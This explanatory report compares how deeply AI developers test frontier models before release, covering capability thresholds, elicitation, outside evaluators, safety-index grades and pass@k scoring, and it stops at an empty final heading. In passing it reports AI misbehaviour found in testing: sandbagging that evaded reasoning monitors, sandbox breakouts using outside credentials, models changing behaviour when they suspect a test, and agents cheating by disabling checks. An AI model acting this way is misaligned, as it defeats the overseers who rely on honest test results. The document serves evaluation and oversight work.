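# Comparing how deeply AI developers evaluate the safety of their models before release

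## What makes one pre-release safety evaluation deeper than another?

A pre-release safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer offers it to users. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run such tests before major releases and publish some of the results. Company staff do most of the testing, and outside evaluators do some of it: government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and firms such as Irregular, which studies hacking.

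Developers put very different amounts of effort into pre-release safety evaluations, but their conclusions can read almost alike. A statement that testing "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability might be based on an afternoon of quiz questions or on months of work by specialists.

### What developers test for, and how

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which ties the company's testing to its release decisions, deals with severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research, which could speed up progress until the company's own checks no longer keep pace. For each ability, the framework sets capability levels at which it calls for stronger protections.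 In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the full engineering work without a human.

Testing for deception is different because testers want to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Developers check whether a model lies, exceeds the authority a user gave it, or hides its reasoning from the software that monitors it. They also look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They test separately for more everyday harms, such as responding poorly to a user who hints at self-harm.

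A question set, or benchmark, takes the fewest resources of any evaluation method. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on virology questions that describe a laboratory problem and list several statements about it. The model earned credit only if it picked all the true statements and none of the false ones. OpenAI set its warning mark near the score of a strong human expert (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

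A model that can answer questions about an attack may be unable to carry it out, so developers also set agent tasks, in which the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps alone. In one hacking benchmark that OpenAI used, the model receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw. It has to build a working attack and retrieve a secret code from a remote machine. A second AI system then checks that the attack used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

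In expert red-teaming, specialists try to defeat the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes testers who wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation, or who know an alternative notation for a chemical compound that a filter might miss. Human uplift trials test most directly how much a model helps people. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets. These trials are slow and expensive, especially in a working biology laboratory.

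### From test results to a release decision

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance. Staff report the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or order a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group uses a further report on the safeguards to judge whether they reduce the risk enough. Company leadership makes the final decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, other frontier developers also typically assess capabilities before safeguards.

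Evaluation scores inform release decisions but don't settle them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was by then rewriting its safety framework. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical and released it with stronger safeguards. Anthropic instead withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's jump in capability, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model could advance to each next stage, and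 had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for falling short of its safety standards.

The public learns about most of this from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its testing. Some developers call it a model card or a safety report. It is usually the only detailed account outsiders get.

### What depth means

An evaluation is deeper if a dangerous model would be less likely to pass it. Depth matters most for a null result, where a test finds no dangerous capability or behaviour. Such a result is little evidence of safety if a dangerous model would have passed as easily as a harmless one.

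People often confuse depth with scope, which covers the risks and versions of the model the tester examined, and whether the tester also examined the company's practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how a deep examination of the wrong part of a company's work can lead to a wrong conclusion about the company. An auditor might establish that the company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model with broader permissions. Or the public service might be secure while the servers that hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are exposed, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor checked.

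Transparency is also separate from depth. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored evaluation reports on how thoroughly they disclosed their methods and context, and deliberately did not judge how well the testing was done. A report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying that choice, so a shallow test could still score highly for disclosure. Length is an even poorer guide to depth. Anthropic's system cards now run past 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, but a card of that size could describe deep tests or many shallow ones. A deep evaluation may also appear shallow in a published report, because developers withhold details of biological tests that could help an attacker.

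Probably the most harmful confusion is to mistake the depth of an evaluation for the safety of the model. An audit here means an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. An assurance level describes how much checking supports the audit's conclusion, and so how far others can rely on it. High assurance means the conclusion is probably right, whether or not it is favorable. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are "very poor".

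Comparing system cards by their findings can therefore be misleading. OpenAI's findings on Astra's hacking ability are alarming partly because OpenAI tested that ability thoroughly. A developer that tested an equally capable model with a short question set could have published much less alarming findings.

### The parts of depth

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into a widely used web browser, it ran the model at its highest effort setting, with web access and up to 64 copies working as assistants. OpenAI still calls its capability results a lower bound, because someone else may find a better way to use the model.

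Safeguards can hide a model's abilities from testers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and on most question sets a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. Astra scored below the warning mark on one of OpenAI's biology sets, but above it once OpenAI counted refusals as correct. A more direct remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained or adjusted to refuse very little.

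Outside evaluators also differ in how much access they get. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model queries and read the replies. Grey-box access includes some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets the evaluator inspect and modify the model fully. Evaluators may also need to see the company's records. Under agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026, four outside organisations can receive source code, training data and saved versions of models, and can talk to the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

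The number of attempts and the amount of computing power a test allows matter because a model's performance varies from one attempt to the next. A model that fails to carry out an attack once may succeed on the fourth try, and a real attacker would keep trying. In some of its tests of resistance to manipulation, OpenAI therefore counts the model as safe only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

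Time has a similar effect. Astra's first working attack on the browser took 29 hours, so a team that stopped after a day would have recorded none. Lack of time affects outside evaluators most. The evaluators in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describe rushed work on terms that the companies largely set. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra; SecureBio cut back its plans and ended up with four. The UK AI Security Institute studied whether Astra could evade monitoring. It stated that lack of time had limited the depth of its analysis, and it made no claim about how well monitoring works on the model overall.

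Realism is harder to judge from outside. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of facts about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology, and that a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles. The target matters too. That first browser attack worked against a build that lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which is a newer difficulty. When OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately underperform and conceal it, monitors that read the model's written reasoning missed most of the cases. This is not evidence that Astra underperforms deliberately without being told to, but it does make a low score less reassuring than it used to be.

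The tested version may also differ from the released one. Evaluators often work on a checkpoint, a version saved during training, while the developer is still changing the model. Even if the model stays the same, a new tool or a looser filter can change what users can do with it, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. Sometimes part of the evidence comes from another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on the company's earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions), and adds that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying traits. This reasoning may well be sound, but it makes the depth of the Opus 5 evaluation depend partly on how Fable 5 was tested.

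Independence affects which tests evaluators run and when they stop. A developer's safety team works under a launch deadline. Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. NPR reports that the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will evaluate Anthropic's work from inside the company, also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms.

Finally, evaluations differ in whether someone else has reproduced their results. Test software has bugs like any other software. Less than three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health questions because it had found that it misconfigured the test. To repeat a test, an outsider would need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these are often hard to get.

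Strength in one of these parts does not always make up for weakness in another. Three months of testing a model that refuses every question may reveal less than a week of testing the helpful-only version, and repeating an unrealistic task a thousand times does not make it more realistic.

### Who wants to compare, and why

A hospital or bank that wants to build on a frontier model can rarely test it thoroughly alone, so it has to rely on checks by others. Insurers have to price rare and possibly enormous losses, and some have responded by excluding AI harms altogether. Investors and regulators face much the same problem, since the developer holds most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that if buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, a careless developer can make much the same safety claims at lower cost, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage.

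Rival developers have a more specific reason to care how deeply a model was tested. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its own safeguards if a competitor released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. To meet those conditions, it would need a fairly exact idea of what the competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards hold. If the competitor had tested lightly, its system card would be a poor source of that information.

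## How much do developers' evaluations differ today?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) provides the fullest side-by-side evidence on developers' testing. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

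The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from system cards, research papers and company policies. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades.

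Risk assessment, the domain that deals most directly with testing, has six indicators. Three cover whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how clearly it explains its elicitation, and whether it runs human uplift trials. The other three cover whether outsiders review the company's evaluations, whether outsiders test the model before release, and whether the company pays outsiders who report flaws.

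Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. On the institute's scale, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, a D means fragmented assessments with no outside review, and an F means no credible assessment. The table lists each company's grade and the dangers it reported testing for in its flagship model.

| Developer and model | Grade | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automated AI research | Deception and misalignment | Manipulation of people |
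|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes | Yes, together with deception |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | F | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
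| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | F | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | F | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Z.ai published GLM 5's score on a benchmark for finding software flaws, but presented it as a measure of the model's ability, not as part of a risk assessment.

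Two reviewers called OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest, although the Future of Life Institute recorded manipulation tests for Anthropic and Google DeepMind but none for GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave a helpful-only version of its model two simulated influence campaigns to run, one to suppress votes and one to polarise a country's public. In a Google DeepMind study with human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed people's beliefs more effectively than a comparison without AI.

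A "yes" in the table can also represent very different kinds of evidence. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could automate AI research by giving it 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments and 20 problems that had each taken its staff at least a day. Google DeepMind used a public benchmark of seven research tasks but left out two because they needed internet access. Anthropic also ran task benchmarks, but it based its decision instead on the trend in its models' overall capability and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy. The officer drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work. xAI published nothing about automating AI research, which one reviewer counted among the "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment.

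### Biology and chemistry compared

All five companies that published a risk assessment tested for help with biological and chemical weapons, so this domain allows the closest comparison.

Anthropic relied heavily on human experts. Nine biology specialists and two chemistry specialists probed Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons, using set scales to rate how much the model helped and how feasible the results were. The model also worked through long virology tasks with specialist software, and Anthropic tested whether it could get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. With the company Dyno Therapeutics, Anthropic also tested how well the model could model and design genetic sequences, a skill that matters more for new weapons than for known ones. The experts found the model strong at pulling together published research, but weak at tasks that needed a new approach and overconfident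 about whether laboratory steps would work. Anthropic concluded that the model needed protections against misuse for known weapons, but had not reached CB-2, the company's higher level, which covers novel weapons.

OpenAI put more weight on scores it could compare with those of human experts. GPT-5.5 answered 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio and 108 short-answer questions about laboratory protocols, for which 19 scientists with PhDs had provided a baseline. Another set had three troubleshooting questions on each of 52 protocols, with a baseline from 12 PhDs. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4% on that set, so a model could beat most experts and still get most of the questions wrong. OpenAI also set two design tasks, one on proteins that bind to 43 chosen targets and one on DNA sequences that attract 11 gene-regulating proteins. The model beat the human baselines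 on some of the knowledge tests but stayed below the thresholds OpenAI had set in advance for the autonomous laboratory and design tasks. The company therefore treated it as High rather than Critical. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also ran their own tests.

Google DeepMind combined multiple-choice questions from public benchmarks with open-ended questions written for different kinds of attacker. Its experts also worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with what a person could find on the web. The company concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate and usable information, but that the information was not novel or complete enough at the critical stages to help an attacker significantly. The model card for 3.1 Pro is short and refers readers to the longer report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, which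 is the source for much of this account. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it considers Gemini 3 Pro its most recent "new" flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. It also said it had made very minor changes to 3.1 Pro after the final round of tests.

Meta tested Muse Spark on scientific knowledge, finding faults in laboratory work, and carrying out scientific tasks alone. It used a helpful-only version and ran its most sensitive tests on isolated computers. The model had no outside tools there, so Meta described those results as a lower bound. Meta rated the model without safeguards "high risk" because it could not rule out that this version would contribute substantially to an attack. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Meta has a lower grade than Google DeepMind but published a more worrying finding about its model than Google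 DeepMind did.

xAI published results from question sets on biological knowledge, laboratory protocols, scientific papers, gene cloning and chemistry. It compared Grok 4.1 with other models and with human scores, but didn't say whether the model had crossed any of the thresholds in its own safety framework. Without that step, a reader can see how Grok 4.1 scored and still not know what score would have worried xAI.

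Four of these five companies used virology questions from SecureBio, but xAI left out the questions with images. Such differences in set-up make even shared tests hard to compare.

The other four companies published no details of any biological or chemical testing, a much larger gap than those among the top four. Readers can debate whether nine biologists were enough for Claude Opus 4.7, but they have no published details of such testing to assess for DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, and the lack of published details doesn't suggest that V4 is harmless.

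### Elicitation, uplift trials and outside checks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported giving their models tools and repeated attempts, and using versions with fewer refusals in at least some tests. At OpenAI, outside researchers received the version with fewer refusals. Google DeepMind reported using its slower "Deep Think" reasoning mode and custom software to help the model plan, but the institute lists no helpful-only version among the company's methods. The institute found only one elicitation step in xAI's card, which was removing safeguards.

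The leaders have run human uplift trials, but not on the models in the index. Anthropic ran two on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. For Opus 4.7, it relied on red-teaming, long tasks and automated tests. The institute found no mention of a randomised trial in OpenAI's system cards since GPT-5. Panoplia Laboratories included Gemini 2.5 Pro in a trial where novices worked in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for that trial, and Google DeepMind cited the early results in the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

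The Future of Life Institute concluded that no company ran uplift trials on the flagship models it had selected. This is correct for those models, but it doesn't hold for every model the companies have built. The institute graded Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and not Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic seems to have saved its most expensive biological tests for its most capable model. That is a sensible use of effort, but a company's testing can therefore look shallower or deeper depending on which model a rater picks.

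None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its safety evaluations. Such a reviewer would check the developer's own tests and logs, and whether the results support the developer's conclusions. This differs from letting outsiders run separate tests on the model, which four of the companies did:

- OpenAI named Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI), SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work autonomously, also had early access, but chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because of limited staff and a longer project with OpenAI.
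- Meta named eight organisations, among them Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and the consulting firm Deloitte.
- Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.
- Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and for misaligned behaviour.

The number of outside testers a developer names is a poor measure of how deeply it evaluates its models. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not publicly mention any, and xAI does not specify in its model card whether outsiders did any testing.

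The timing of outside tests differed too. OpenAI's outside testers finished after the company's staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely, whereas Meta's finished before wide internal use of Muse Spark. Outside tests that end after wide internal use begins can still protect the public, but the developer learns too late about risks inside the company.

Rewards for reporting flaws mostly apply after a model's release. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new universal method of bypassing its biological safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar find in GPT-5.5. xAI's programme pays for ordinary security flaws but explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models. The institute found no public programme at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

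### What has changed since June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced the models that the reviewers graded. In November, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos.

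Anthropic's biological testing of this model went well beyond what it reported for Opus 4.7. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Sixteen people worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another 16 worked on one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Most participants said that they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. These judgements are weaker evidence than results from a group that worked without it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were.

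Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but points out that the company didn't make clear what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. The group MCNAIR reviewed the same decision for the previous model, Mythos 5.1. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it knew of was one Anthropic introduced in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so its automated biological testing may be falling behind.

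Outside testing has also grown. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. It judged that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but said it was uncertain about this. METR based its judgment partly on results that Anthropic supplied, and Mowshowitz thinks it had to rely on something close to anecdote.

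The model came closer to a second threshold for AI research, which is met if AI is doubling the speed of Anthropic's own research. Anthropic said that internal use of the model was not doing so. Mowshowitz objects that the best estimate was a speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so a doubling was well within the range. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, though on the basis of what it expected from future models. The extra testing didn't settle whether the model met the threshold, because the result was so close to it.

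Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Some of this drop could reflect the model behaving better because it suspected a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests.

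OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra in September was deeper than its testing of GPT-5.5 in at least one respect. GPT-5.5 stayed below the Critical level for hacking partly because it could not produce a complete working attack on well-defended real software by itself. OpenAI kept testing Astra until it produced such an attack on a real browser. Like Anthropic, OpenAI judges progress largely against its own earlier models. For example, it reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. Later in September, OpenAI replaced some of its alignment tests and added Astra's new results to the card, so anyone comparing Astra with a later model has to check which version of a test each score comes from.

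Whether the gap between developers has widened depends on which companies are compared. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F and Z.ai fell from D to D-. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades. OpenAI fell to C according to the index's table but stayed at C+ according to its text. These grades suggest that Meta moved closer to the leaders while xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell further behind, although overall grades cover much more than testing. Since June, Anthropic and OpenAI have deepened some of their tests. If the companies with failing grades have not improved theirs, the gap has widened, but evidence that ends on 3 June cannot show whether they have, or how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4.

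### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies publish and has to assume that official reports are true. It admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, so an F could mean that a company did no testing or that it tested and kept the results private. The survey helps a little, because Z.ai answered no when asked about outside testing, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply.

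To earn an A for risk assessment, a company needs both excellent evaluations and a finding of "no serious harm potential", so a developer that tested thoroughly and discovered a serious problem could lose marks for what it found. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the six indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Meta's D+ looks somewhat harsh given that its testing covered four domains and involved eight outside organisations, but outsiders can't tell which indicators lowered its grade. For these reasons, small differences between grades shouldn't count for much.

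The institute itself wants stronger external controls on AI companies, and one of its seven reviewers founded an advocacy group for AI regulation. Some indicators outside the risk-assessment domain reflect that outlook. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute's outlook is less of a problem for the detailed tables, since readers can check them against the system cards. Checking is worthwhile because the index contains some errors. For instance, its text describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether outside tests came before or after internal use, but its tables include Meta's answer too.

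China requires developers to complete security assessments and filings before they offer generative AI services to the public, and a recommended national standard describes how to do the assessments. China has no binding national rule on the frontier-model risks that the index emphasises. The institute explains this to its reviewers and suggests that Chinese firms may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. A developer in China may therefore put its effort into checks on other subjects, for a regulator rather than the public. Reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing misaligned behaviour, but under current harms. China's rules can't explain every failing grade, since Mistral works in the European Union and also got an F.

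Other ratings offer only a partial cross-check. The non-profit SaferAI, whose criteria the institute borrows for another domain, rates companies' published safety frameworks, which are promises about testing more than evidence of it. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research centre, comes closer. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, and does not evaluate the models. An earlier comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), covers three of the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither comparison includes the companies at the bottom of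 the index.

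## Why are published results hard to compare, and would a common reporting format help?

Even a reader with every system card would struggle to rank the models, because each company judges its results against thresholds it wrote itself. The Future of Life Institute collected the companies' conclusions on hacking for its July 2026 index, and they have little in common. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" but below "Critical". Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an "alert threshold" but not "Cyber Uplift Level 1". Meta called the risk from Muse Spark "moderate". xAI gave Grok 4.1 no rating. Anthropic's safety policy didn't call for a rating on hacking, so the company reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly as capable as the model before it.

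OpenAI rates what a model can do, while Meta rates how much risk the model adds, so the same model could get a "High" from OpenAI and a "moderate" from Meta without either company being wrong. Meta chose "moderate" for Muse Spark because it judged that the model would not materially change the threat from network break-ins, large-scale attacks on critical flaws, or fraud.

### Different tests, run in different ways

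The tests behind the labels differ too, and outsiders can't inspect many of them. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that Anthropic described the questions too generally for readers to tell whether answering them required recalling facts or planning.

Even a shared test can have easy and hard versions. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a set of SecureBio's virology questions in a format with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires the model to pick out every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling and hidden a real improvement. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio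 had not yet published its recommendation, so neither was at fault, but a reader of the o3 report would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on these questions.

Human uplift trials are even harder to compare. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found small samples, missing control conditions, and tasks and scoring rules that varied too much for a meaningful comparison.

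Testers also give models different tools and different amounts of computing power. In the hacking tests in the index, Google DeepMind's software prompted the model to plan and let it search the web. Meta supplied an operating system designed for security testing. Anthropic switched off extended thinking but gave the model a tool for reasoning between steps. The UK AI Security Institute set limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) when it tested GPT-5.5 on simulated networks. If two models are equally capable, the one given better tools or more computing power will look more dangerous.

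Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how common such problems are across about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% margin about half the time. 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. The data cover AI benchmarks of all kinds, not dangerous-capability tests specifically, but there is little reason to expect those tests to be easier to repeat when so many of them are private.

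A result may also come from a version of the model that is never released. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of an OpenAI model on questions about molecular biology methods. The checkpoint refused none of them and scored 56.2%. Only Claude Opus 4 had scored higher, but it had refused more than half of the questions and was scored only on those it answered. If those tended to be the easier questions, Opus 4 may not be the stronger model. The model that OpenAI went on to release may also score differently from the checkpoint.

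Scores are also hard to compare over time, even within one company. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare the new scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, datasets and graders change. Instead, it published new scores for an earlier model beside those for GPT-5.6.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 contained only tests with safeguards in place, which can hide a model's abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes more deliberate selection in tests of general ability, where some companies have tried several variants of a model to suit a particular benchmark or compared their new model with a competitor's outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues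 don't claim that anyone has done this with safety tests, but they think it could happen.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, as Claude Mythos 5.2 may have done in Anthropic's sandbox tests. Counting how often a model says it suspects a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, according to *Best Practice*, guidance completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. The guidance also says that researchers are still working out how to measure this.

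Models can also cheat, for example by searching for a benchmark's answers online or by disabling a check that their work failed. The US government's CAISI found cheating in its own tests of AI agents. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, suggests that evaluators read the transcripts and agree on what an agent may use in each benchmark. Otherwise, one tester may count a result as a success when another would throw it out.

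### A worked example: repeated attempts at hacking tasks

The number of attempts a tester allows can alone change a model's score greatly. Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails any one attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

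pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task 20% of the time, it scores 20% when it gets one attempt (k = 1). With 12 attempts, the same model scores about 93%, because the probability that it fails every time is 0.8^12, or about 7%.

| Chance of success on each attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 46% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

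The companies in the index used different values of k. The Future of Life Institute lists pass@1 for Anthropic's test of Opus 4.7 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which the model has to reproduce known software flaws, and pass@10 for the same model on 35 capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark. OpenAI used pass@12 over 16 attempts for GPT-5.5 on its own selection of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but pass@1 over three attempts on another benchmark, CVE-Bench. The institute's entry for Cybench describes the test as pass@10 but gives the score, 96%, as pass@1. Anthropic may have made ten attempts at each task and averaged them, but the entry doesn't make this clear.

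"Pass@12 over 16 attempts" means that the model tries each task 16 times and the tester estimates how likely it is that 12 attempts would include a success. The standard method is to calculate the share of all possible sets of 12 attempts from those 16 that contain at least one success. A task that the model solved once then scores 75%, and one that it solved twice scores 95%. Under pass@1, the task solved once would score about 6%.

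Readers can't use the formula to convert one company's score on a whole benchmark into another company's metric. Suppose a model averages 20% at pass@1. Its pass@12 could be anywhere from 20%, if it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, to about 93%, if it has a 20% chance on every task. Finding the actual figure requires the results for each task, which system cards seldom include.

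A higher k usually tests more deeply whether a model lacks an ability. Since real attackers can usually retry, a low score after 12 attempts is much more reassuring than a low score after one. But at higher k, scores bunch together at the top. In the table, a model that succeeds half the time leads one that succeeds a fifth of the time by 30 points at k = 1, but by only 7 points at k = 12. GPT-5.5 had saturated OpenAI's capture-the-flag set, meaning that it scored too high for the test to measure further progress.

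### Reporting how a test was run

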